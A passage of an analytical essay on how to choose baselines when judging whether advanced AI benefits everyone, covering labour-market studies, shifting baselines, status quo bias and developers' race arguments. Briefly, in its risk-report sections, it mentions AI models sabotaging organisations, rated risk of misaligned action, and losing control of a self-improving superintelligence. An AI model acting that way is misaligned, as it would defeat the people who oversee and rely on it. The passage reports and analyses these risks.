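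Economists who appraise public projects met this problem long ago. J. Price Gittinger's World Bank manual on agricultural projects (1982) tells analysts to compare the situation with a project to the situation without it, and warns that this differs from comparing before with after. Harvests might have grown without the project, or they might have shrunk, in which case a project that kept them steady did some good that a before-and-after comparison would miss.

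The US government applies the same rule to regulation. In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation. The baseline should be "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". An agency may assume that this world will resemble the present only if that is a reasonable forecast. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference, the agency should consider reporting results for more than one.

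That wording dates from 2003. Hay and Xie (2023) explain in *Circular A-4* that OMB proposed a revision in April 2023, after the original had guided agencies for 20 years. OMB finished the revision that November, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The choice of version doesn't matter here, because the 2023 text also compared a rule with a forecast of the world without it.

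Agencies can follow the rule and still get the baseline wrong. In *N. Carolina Wildlife v. N. Carolina Dep't Transp* (2012), a federal appeals court reviewed plans for a toll road near Charlotte. Officials had compared conditions in 2035 with the road to a "no build" alternative, but some of the forecasts behind that alternative assumed the road existed. The court ruled against the officials for failing to disclose that assumption. An economist describing 2040 without advanced AI could easily repeat the mistake by starting from an official growth forecast that already allowed for AI.

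### Young workers since ChatGPT

Researchers who study AI's effect on jobs face the same choice with real data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to follow employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. For workers aged 22 to 25, the records support several quite different headlines:

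| Comparison for workers aged 22 to 25 | Change in employment |
|---|---:|
| All jobs, June 2026 against November 2022 | −2% |
| Two most exposed groups, June 2026 against November 2022 | −11% |
| Two most exposed groups, against the growth of the other three | −19% |
| Most exposed group against least exposed | −18 points |
| The same, allowing for education | −9 points |
| The same, allowing for education, interest rates and remote work | −8 points |

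Employment in the more exposed jobs fell to 89% of its starting level, while employment in the less exposed jobs rose to 110%. The 19% figure is the gap between the two, since 89 is 19% less than 110. Attributing this gap to AI requires assuming that, without AI, employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate.

There are two reasons to doubt that. The two kinds of job were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Also, adjusting for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. This second result is hard to interpret, because graduates' jobs may have suffered for a reason unrelated to AI, or AI may replace exactly what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

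Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the case for AI as the cause is flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures do not establish the cause, but they give some evidence that AI matters: the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, older workers in the same occupations show no similar pattern, and the losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

AI may also have changed the comparison group. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and AI leads ten of the first group to take the second kind of job. Exposed employment is now 90 and other employment is 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. The American figures are similar, with an 11% fall in exposed employment, a 10% rise in other employment and hardly any change in the total. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between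 more and less exposed jobs, but switching rates would not count a graduate who trained as a nurse when she once would have become a programmer, and who may well have lost something even though she has a job.

*Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined hiring on permanent contracts in France. Hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). If hiring in the most exposed occupations would have fallen by 7.5% without AI, about a quarter of the fall there would have happened anyway. In a newspaper article, *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés* ("AI steals 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates"), Delacroix (2026) attributes the whole 28% to AI and leaves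 out the 7.5%, which is the same mistake as the one about Chi.

The headline also equates hiring with employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported that departures of young people from permanent contracts fell too, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A firm that loses fewer people can hire fewer without shrinking. When Bergeaud and colleagues compared firms instead of occupations, they found no significant difference in total employment between heavy users of AI and the rest.

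Other comparisons produce different results. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that Swedish researchers compared young workers within the same employer and found a 6.5% relative fall in exposed occupations. They attributed the wider drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's conclusion that AI adoption was not the main driver of the decline in early-career employment in Denmark.

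The pattern in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) resembles Ben's. In a national US survey, the number of young people in highly exposed jobs barely changed, so a before-and-after comparison would show little effect. Yet the number was about 12% lower than it would have been if employment in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, had changed for young workers as it did for older workers.

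Finding a comparison group will probably get harder. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026. Soon there may be few workplaces left that even roughly represent an economy without generative AI.

### A starting point that keeps moving

In a one-page essay on fisheries in 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly warned of what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists, he wrote, treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and that generation treats the smaller stocks as normal. Pauly mentions a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting into his mackerel nets off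 Denmark. Later scientists had no reason to think that tuna were missing from those waters.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. The younger fishers had not seen most of the other species' decline because it happened before they started fishing.

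A moving baseline preserves the total change if someone adds up the changes recorded at every review, since the sum equals the change from the first baseline. Reviewers lose track of losses when they discard earlier results or ignore small changes. Suppose Chi's ten-point fall is spread evenly over 14 years, with a review every two years. Reviewers will measure a fall of about 1.4 points each time. If they treat anything under two points as noise, they will report no harm in seven reviews in a row. A company that compares each new AI model only with models already released runs a similar risk.

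Renewing a pledge can also move its baseline. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they said they wanted AI to "benefit humanity as a whole", and very few people had used anything like a chatbot. When Altman and Pachocki repeated the promise in June 2026, AI was part of daily life for a large share of humanity. Suppose Eli, the translator who lost most of his clients to chatbots, had a well-being of 60 in 2015, has 45 in 2026 and will have 52 in 2040. In 2040 he will be eight points worse off than when the pledge was first made but seven points better off than when it was renewed, although its wording has hardly changed. Gains can also be left out of the comparison, since a patient whom AI helped to cure in 2025 is already healthy in a 2026 baseline.

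The obvious remedy is to fix the starting date, but the earlier that date is, the more of the change since then has nothing to do with AI. A comparison that starts in 2015 includes a pandemic and a surge in inflation as well as the arrival of chatbots. An early starting date therefore works best alongside an estimate of how people would have fared without AI, rather than in place of one.

### Plans and entitlements

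Someone could accept all this and still think that AI should not leave anyone with lower well-being than they have today, whatever would have happened otherwise. Jeremy Bentham's classic argument for protecting what people already have is that they plan around what they expect to keep, so losing it hurts more than never having had it. A 50-year-old translator chose her training and her mortgage based on the income she has now. If AI halves that income, she cannot go back and choose differently. Ben, by contrast, never had the three extra points he missed, and may not have planned around them.

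This is a good reason to care about falls, but it doesn't fully support a frozen baseline, because people also plan around trends. A student who borrows for a law degree is relying on a projection of the legal jobs of 2030. A floor can also make developers responsible for losses they did not cause. Keeping Chi at 50 means making up the five points she would have lost without AI, which looks more like a job for a welfare state than a developer's obligation.

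### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord argue in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that attachment to the present is often bias. They cite an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar as a reward and could then swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had been given, though the experimenters had chosen it for them.

Their test applies to any quantity that could go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising it would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, needs to give an explanation of why the present level happens to be best. Without one, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

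Someone who opposes more advanced AI but would also hate to lose the AI of 2026 has to explain why the 2026 level is best. Some critics don't need to, because they would prefer less AI, as many of the American parents who favoured a ban in schools presumably would. Others can answer that today's models have known faults, whereas much more capable ones might kill everyone, so advancing AI carries a risk that returning to weaker models does not.

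Bostrom and Ord accept that risk and the burden of a transition can each justify keeping things as they are. To separate objections based on that burden from status quo bias, they add a second test. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors prevent this with a permanent genetic treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, so people are about to become cleverer than ever. Few would want to reverse the treatment to prevent that. If so, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been worth having even without the chemical.

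The philosopher Jacob Nebel replied in 2015 that favouring the status quo can be rational, because people can reasonably care more about valuable things that already exist than about equally valuable replacements. G. A. Cohen had defended a similar conservatism. Someone who loves an old building, for example, can reasonably prefer it to a slightly better replacement. This reply seems right, and it could justify protecting a language or a craft that AI might displace. It gives much less support to measuring everyone's well-being from a particular date, because people can't cherish an amount of well-being the way they cherish a building.

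### Sunstein on neutrality

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to treating the status quo as a neutral baseline. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to a 60-hour week. Sunstein argues in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the judges took the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, so changing it looked like taking sides. But that distribution depended on property and contract laws, which governments had also made.

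The world in 2026 also reflects decisions by governments and courts, such as whether a company may train a model on a novelist's books without paying her. A baseline frozen in that year takes both the novelist's position and the company's as given. If a new law later makes the company pay, its shareholders may fall below their 2026 level and count as losers, while the novelist appears to receive a windfall. Someone who thinks the company should have paid from the start would call both changes a correction.

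Another legal scholar, David Bernstein, disputes Sunstein's account of what the *Lochner* judges were doing, but the argument about baselines can hold even if Bernstein is right. A more serious objection is that people rely on laws even though governments made them, and could hardly plan if every entitlement were always open to revision. Sunstein can accept this, because he claims only that existing distributions need a defence like any other arrangement, not that they are unjust.

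Reliance is a reasonable defence, but it is much stronger for a mid-career translator than for an investor who bought shares last month knowing that the law might change. It does least for people who have little to lose, such as the around 800 million who live on less than $3 a day, by World Bank estimates. A developer could keep a promise to leave them no worse off than they are now without improving their lives at all.

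## Compared with a world where a rival builds it first

Several frontier developers say that the technology they are building could kill everyone. They tend to explain why they build it anyway by comparing themselves with their competitors. Using this rival-first baseline requires specifying three things, but developers seldom specify all of them: which rival would otherwise have built advanced AI first, how much worse that rival's AI would be for people, and how much sooner or later it would arrive.

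### Filling in the blanks

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, the rival left all three much worse off than our developer did. Suppose instead that there are two possible rivals, one reckless and one careful.

| Who builds advanced AI first | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Our developer | 90 | 52 | 40 | 182 |
| Reckless rival | 40 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Careful rival | 85 | 56 | 44 | 185 |

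Our developer benefits everyone compared with the reckless rival, but compared with the careful one it benefits only Ana, and its total is three points lower. If nobody knows which rival would have won, one can weight the two by their probabilities. All three people then have better prospects with our developer if the chance that the reckless rival would have won is above about 29%. But if the careful rival would in fact have won, our developer makes Ben and Chi worse off, even if their prospects looked better beforehand.

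Building advanced AI before a rival can count for or against a developer. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people die every six months. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a developer that builds it six months before an equally safe rival would save millions of lives. But safety researchers and governments would also have six months less to prepare.

Someone deciding whether to build frontier AI at all should use the world in which they stay out as the baseline, rather than the one in which they compete and lose. A developer that competes and comes second may have pushed the winner to go faster, and the winner may have learned from its models. If that developer had never entered, the same rival might have finished later and taken more care.

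### Better than a rival, or good for everyone

A developer can use this baseline to claim that it would do a better job than its rival, or that everyone benefits if it builds advanced AI. Evidence for the first claim is often taken as evidence for the second, but a developer can be better than its rival even if both do terrible damage. Suppose the developer's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the rival's has a 20% chance. By building its AI first, the developer halves the risk, but it also exposes eight billion people to a 10% risk that they would not face if nobody built advanced AI. Harman would call halving the risk a possible justification rather than a benefit.

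"Everyone" also includes people who would have done well if the rival had won, such as its shareholders and staff. Suppose Fay, who owns a large stake in the reckless rival, would be at 80 if the rival had won but is at 55 because our developer won. Counting her, the total is 237 with our developer and 170 with the rival, so our developer is still clearly better overall. But Fay is worse off, so our developer has not benefited everyone, even by the baseline most favorable to it.

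### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI began with a version of the race argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk answered that the idea was probably worth a conversation. In June Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", with five people, including himself and Musk, deciding any unclear cases. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made these emails public in 2024.

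In his May email, Altman named the rival but did not fill in the other two blanks. Musk said more about what he feared in 2016, when he wrote that it would be really bad news if Google's AI lab DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. By 2017 some of OpenAI's founders were applying the same reasoning to him. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his worry about DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, creating an AI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

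In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. People who make the race argument usually leave out the conclusion that a developer should sometimes help its rival.

OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This is consistent with the rival-first baseline. OpenAI would gain little by beating a good rival, and competing might do harm by contributing to the late-stage race that it worries would leave no time for safety precautions. The weakness of the clause is that it names no outside judge of which projects are value-aligned, and a company has an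 obvious motive to conclude that its competitors are not.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. *Claude's Constitution* describes the company's position as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the argument goes, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The rival is any developer of that second type, so the argument still holds if one competitor becomes more careful, provided another careless one remains.

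It also assumes that safety is the right way to rank developers. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted a version of this passage and replied that the real risk was the rich and powerful keeping the technology for themselves. Someone with that worry might prefer a company that publishes its models to a more careful one that doesn't.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. So the founders of all three companies wanted to be an alternative to an earlier developer they distrusted, and each new company added a competitor to the race. A baseline that takes the race as given doesn't count that side effect.

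### China as the rival

In other versions of the argument, the rival is a country. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, Altman described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies lead in AI and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay in January 2026 that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if companies in democracies all stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

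Amodei's essay addresses the timing, but its answer creates a problem for Anthropic. If other companies are nearly as fast, people would get most of what AI offers at nearly the same time without Anthropic, so the company's claim to benefit them has to rest almost entirely on how it builds AI.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes the country as racing for "global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The plan promises a golden age for "the American people", which is easier to defend on this baseline than a promise to everyone. China has about 1.4 billion people, and it is far from obvious that each of them will be better off if American companies win. An American win might help a dissident whom the Chinese state could otherwise watch more closely, but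 it might well not help an engineer at a Chinese AI company.

An argument about China also supports a single American company less than it supports American companies as a group. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google were still ahead of every Chinese developer, the new leader would probably be American. For a company to use China as the rival in its comparison, it has to show that its own work makes the difference between an American and a Chinese lead. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, drily observed that OpenAI had recently paused its training runs for two weeks and the United States had not lost to China, though two weeks is too short to show much about the effects of a longer pause.

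Some of the companies in the race also say they would rather slow down. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) reported that both companies published papers in June 2026 calling for a global slowdown in frontier development. Within the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to go public. A developer can do all this without hypocrisy if it believes that coordinated building would be best, its own building second best, and a rival's worst. But a developer with that ranking accepts that people could be better off than under its own plan.

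### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic has come closer than most developers to writing down a comparison of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) mainly assesses catastrophic risks, such as AI models sabotaging the organisations that use them or helping terrorists make biological weapons. It also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's "operating as a frontier AI company", which covers only the company's "differential impacts, beyond those of the industry as a whole".

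A company's differential impact is its impact minus what the rest of the industry would have done anyway. If scientists discover a drug with Claude that they would have discovered just as soon with ChatGPT, the drug doesn't count toward Anthropic's differential impact. The baseline is therefore a world in which the other developers carry on and Anthropic has dropped out of the leading group, rather than today's world or a world without advanced AI. This is close to the rival-first baseline, though Anthropic doesn't say which competitor would take its place or who would build advanced AI first.

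Anthropic gives three reasons why being at the frontier lets it do good it otherwise could not, one of which is that it can steer AI towards especially useful work in areas such as the life sciences, education and healthcare. It offers nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days.

Another argument is that Anthropic can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy and for governments to require. These practices include methods for training models to behave as intended, defences against the theft of models, and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic argues that it has to work out the costs inside a competitive company, because anywhere else it would be "simply theorizing" about how to make the practices work.

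Anthropic's remaining reason is that it can inform the public and policymakers about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The company thinks people take its warnings more seriously because it builds some of the most capable models. Unlike its safety practices, informing people could help even if no other developer copied Anthropic.

Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company able to carry out these activities. It adds that it does not want to stay at the frontier "at all costs".

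The comparison is stricter than most corporate claims of benefit, since Anthropic takes no credit for anything its competitors would have provided. But it leaves out the size of any benefit and what the competitors would have done instead. OpenAI also offers discounts to nonprofits, so on this baseline only the difference between the two companies' offers should count.

Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI is harder to leave out. By competing, the company may cause the whole industry to move faster, which is as much a differential impact as any discount. Anthropic discusses this effect in a separate section and mentions it again in the conclusion as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". It also suggests that moving faster could have an advantage, because advanced AI might accelerate less abruptly if it arrives before computer hardware is as plentiful as it could be. An honest estimate of the effect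 may be impossible, but a cost-benefit test gives only weak support to its conclusion when one of the largest entries is unknown.

A "societal" test also adds gains and losses together, so passing it cannot show that AI is going "well for everyone", which is what the company says it wants.

### What changed by August

In February Anthropic wrote that its section on benefits might have to carry more weight if the risks rose. Six months later, its risk ratings were higher:

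| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other misaligned action by AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the August ratings. Anthropic said that its arguments would probably still support a "very low" rating for misaligned action, but that it chose the higher rating because it was more uncertain, partly after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It still believed that it passed the societal cost-benefit test, but acknowledged that the balance could shift as its models became more capable.

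The list of benefits changed more. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the August section added Anthropic's long delay in releasing Mythos Preview, a model it first gave to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The section also added Anthropic's refusal to give up its limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, its opposition to a federal law that would override state AI laws, and its work on its models' character and welfare. Several of these additions are things Anthropic refused to do or delayed, whereas February's examples were mostly things it had made, published or advised on.

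Whether this kind of restraint counts as a benefit depends heavily on the baseline. Delaying Mythos Preview was a benefit compared with a world in which a less careful company built an equally powerful model and released it immediately. A world without advanced AI would have had no such model to delay, so the delay doesn't count as a benefit against that baseline.

Mowshowitz sums up the section as "You should see the other guy". He gives Anthropic some credit for its record but thinks it falls far short of what people had hoped for. He points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its existence is worthwhile. He sees a case on both sides and thinks much depends on how the company uses its position later.

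Anthropic's August account of acceleration suggests that a rival's progress depends partly on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the account covers competitors that train their models on Claude's outputs or use Claude to develop their own AI, research that spreads from Anthropic to other companies, and investors who see from Anthropic's success how profitable AI can be. He adds that competitors push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this is having a large effect on OpenAI in particular. If so, Anthropic has helped to create the rival it compares itself with, and that rival would be slower or weaker in a world without Anthropic at the frontier.

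Which company counts as the rival can also depend on who is ahead. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic was using an unreleased model, stronger than its public ones, for its own work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quoted an outside comment that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it alone did not pause internally, which made Anthropic the rival for anyone at OpenAI who feared that outcome.

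### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself might slip out of people's control and leave power in very few hands, but the company still "races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

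The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and several philosophers. Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

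A coalition this broad could hardly agree on what should happen instead. Soares would compare Anthropic with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, while Verdon presumably would not. The statement avoids this disagreement by naming no alternative. It objects that Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company. It doesn't claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Google, and its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too.

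The statement therefore disputes a different claim from the one the race argument supports. Anthropic could be the safest frontier developer and still not be safe. Mowshowitz (2026) made this point a few weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, saying that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still be insufficient. Evidence that OpenAI is worse would not answer the signatories, who could themselves show that Anthropic is unsafe without proving that the world would be better off without it.

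The two sides come closest to a direct disagreement over pausing. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety's announcement criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February. Anthropic had used the rival-first baseline to defend that change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would "set the pace", while the more careful could no longer study safety or do as much public good. This could leave the world less safe. But Anthropic also said that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitments because of what it expected its rivals to do.

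Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The worry is reasonable for any developer that fills in the three blanks itself, including Anthropic and its competitors, because it can use each one to make its rivals look worse.

Amodei spoke about safety at the stock market debut the next day, though not in direct reply to the statement. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quoted him as saying there is a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people pay little attention to safety and how it will go if they are obsessed with it. Many of the signatories would probably agree, and would add that the industry would not be racing if it were obsessed with safety.

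## Whether the race argument holds

A developer can be right that its rivals are worse and still do harm by competing with them. According to the race argument, a developer should build frontier AI because a worse one would otherwise build it first. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. That builder would do worse than we would.
3. Our taking part makes it likelier that a better builder comes first.
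4. Our taking part doesn't make the race faster or more dangerous by more than that gain is worth.
5. No better option is available, such as coordination.

Developers mostly argue about their rivals and say much less about their own effect on the race or the alternatives to it. Some moral objections would still apply even if all five premises were true.

### When building beats staying out

Suppose a developer must either build advanced AI or stay out. If it builds, it finishes first with probability p, and otherwise a rival does. If it stays out, the rival builds with probability q. Let U be the value of the world in which our developer builds, R the value of the world in which the rival builds, and Z the value of the world in which neither does, either because nobody builds advanced AI or because developers build it together under shared rules. Building then offers better prospects than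 staying out when

pU + (1 − p)R > qR + (1 − q)Z

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, total well-being in 2040 is 182 if our developer builds and 90 if the rival does. If our developer has a 60% chance of finishing first, building is worth 145 on average. The value of staying out depends on q and on Z, which is 160 in the world without advanced AI and 205 in the coordinated world. The table shows how likely the rival must be to build before our developer does better by building. In the second row, racing makes our developer cut corners, so its own AI leads to a world worth 100.

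| | Alternative is no advanced AI | Alternative is coordination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Our developer's world is worth 182 | q above 0.21 | q above 0.52 |
| Racing lowers it to 100 | q above 0.91 | q above 0.95 |

The same condition is easier to interpret in another form:

p(U − R) > (1 − q)(Z − R)

The left side is the chance that our developer wins, times how much better its world is than the rival's. The right side is the chance that the rival won't build if we stay out, times how much better a world where neither builds is than the rival's.

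Using the rival-first baseline means assuming that q is 1. The right side is then zero, so Z no longer matters, and our developer passes as long as its world is better than the rival's and it has some chance of winning. Even the developer whose world is worth 100 passes, because the rival's is worth 90. Yet if the real alternative is coordination, that developer should stay out even when the rival is 94% likely to build.

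These thresholds are for total well-being, and a promise to benefit everyone is harder to keep. If the alternative is no advanced AI, Ana has better prospects when our developer builds, however unlikely the rival is to build. Ben does only if q is above 0.45, and Chi only if it is above 0.60. If the alternative is coordination, q must be above 0.25 for Ana, 0.57 for Ben and 0.80 for Chi.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar choice for a state. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If the US doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate the US. A government that cares only about national survival will build one, because 10% is less than 20%. The decision reverses if an agreement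 could reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10%. It also reverses for someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than Chinese domination, unless China would be more than 50% likely to lose control of what it built.

### One company or every company

It is hard to deny that if one company doesn't build advanced AI, someone else will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of whose developers dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can each act alone, the least cautious one tends to decide for everybody. If ten independent developers each have a 10% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If one drops out, the chance is still 61%.

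But developers aren't independent, because they watch one another, buy chips from the same suppliers and answer to a small number of governments. Katzke and Futerman expect that only a few rich states with data centres and chip factories could build a superintelligence. So q may be close to 1 when "we" means one company, and much lower when it means every American company, or the United States and China together. A chief executive may be right that somebody else will build it if her company doesn't, but a president would need separate evidence to make the same claim about a country.

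If every American developer stopped, China would be the most likely remaining builder. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that he found no support for this story in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment. They add that researchers were still moving between countries and that many leading models were free to download, neither of which one would expect in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

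This evidence is limited because public statements and spending wouldn't reveal a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. More importantly, China could build advanced AI without racing. A Chinese company that followed the American ones at its own pace might build it some years later. Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings are therefore better evidence that there is time to negotiate than that China would never build advanced AI.

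### Worse hands

Some of the danger of advanced AI may be the same whoever builds it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even a well-meaning developer could lose control of one. Yet arguments about who should build advanced AI usually concern character, such as which company is more careful or which government is more democratic.

If any builder of advanced AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that outcome counts as zero, the average value of our developer's world falls from 182 to 91 and that of the rival's from 90 to 45. This halves the difference between them, while the world without advanced AI is still worth 160. Building is now the better choice for our developer only if the rival is more than 76% likely to build, up from 21%. A shared danger therefore weakens the race argument even though our developer's world is still worth about twice as much as the rival's.

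Katzke and Futerman also question whether the United States would stay a liberal democracy if it won the race. They agree that, provided it does, a world led by the United States is preferable to one led by China or Russia. But the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to the problem because a rushed project will probably be secret and leave little time for public oversight.

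Comparing today's American and Chinese governments therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the worlds they would create. The two countries still aren't equal, since American courts and elections could restrain the people in charge for at least a while.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* goes further, suggesting that if superintelligence stayed under control, there would be so much wealth that it would hardly matter whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg was in charge, as long as the winner wasn't a sadist. That seems too relaxed, because a ruler can deny people freedom without being a sadist, and Rendall and colleagues think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

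### What a lead is worth

Being first with a new technology rarely matters. As Astral Codex Ten points out, Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has it. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. A country two years behind in AI would ordinarily have slightly worse AI, much as it might have slightly worse aircraft.

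The exception is a fast takeoff, in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. But this is also when developers would have the least time to check that the system still did what they wanted. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about states, arguing that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other countries to catch up, and that methods of controlling it would then have trouble keeping up too. The claim that losing the race would be a catastrophe is therefore inconsistent with the claim that AI is too ordinary to be dangerous.

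People who worry about losing the race can reply that a fast takeoff looks more plausible than it used to. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. The quantity of code is a crude measure of progress, but if AI is speeding up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking.

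There is little evidence about how large the leads are. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic refers to democracies' current lead over authoritarian states but doesn't give its size. Bostrom puts the leading developer's head start at a matter of months, and Amodei says others would build powerful AI nearly as fast as Anthropic. Comparisons of public models can also miss what companies haven't released. Mowshowitz describes an internal Anthropic model called Model 2. On one general index of capabilities, it is only about a month's progress ahead of the company's other models, though he suspects this estimate is too low. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5.

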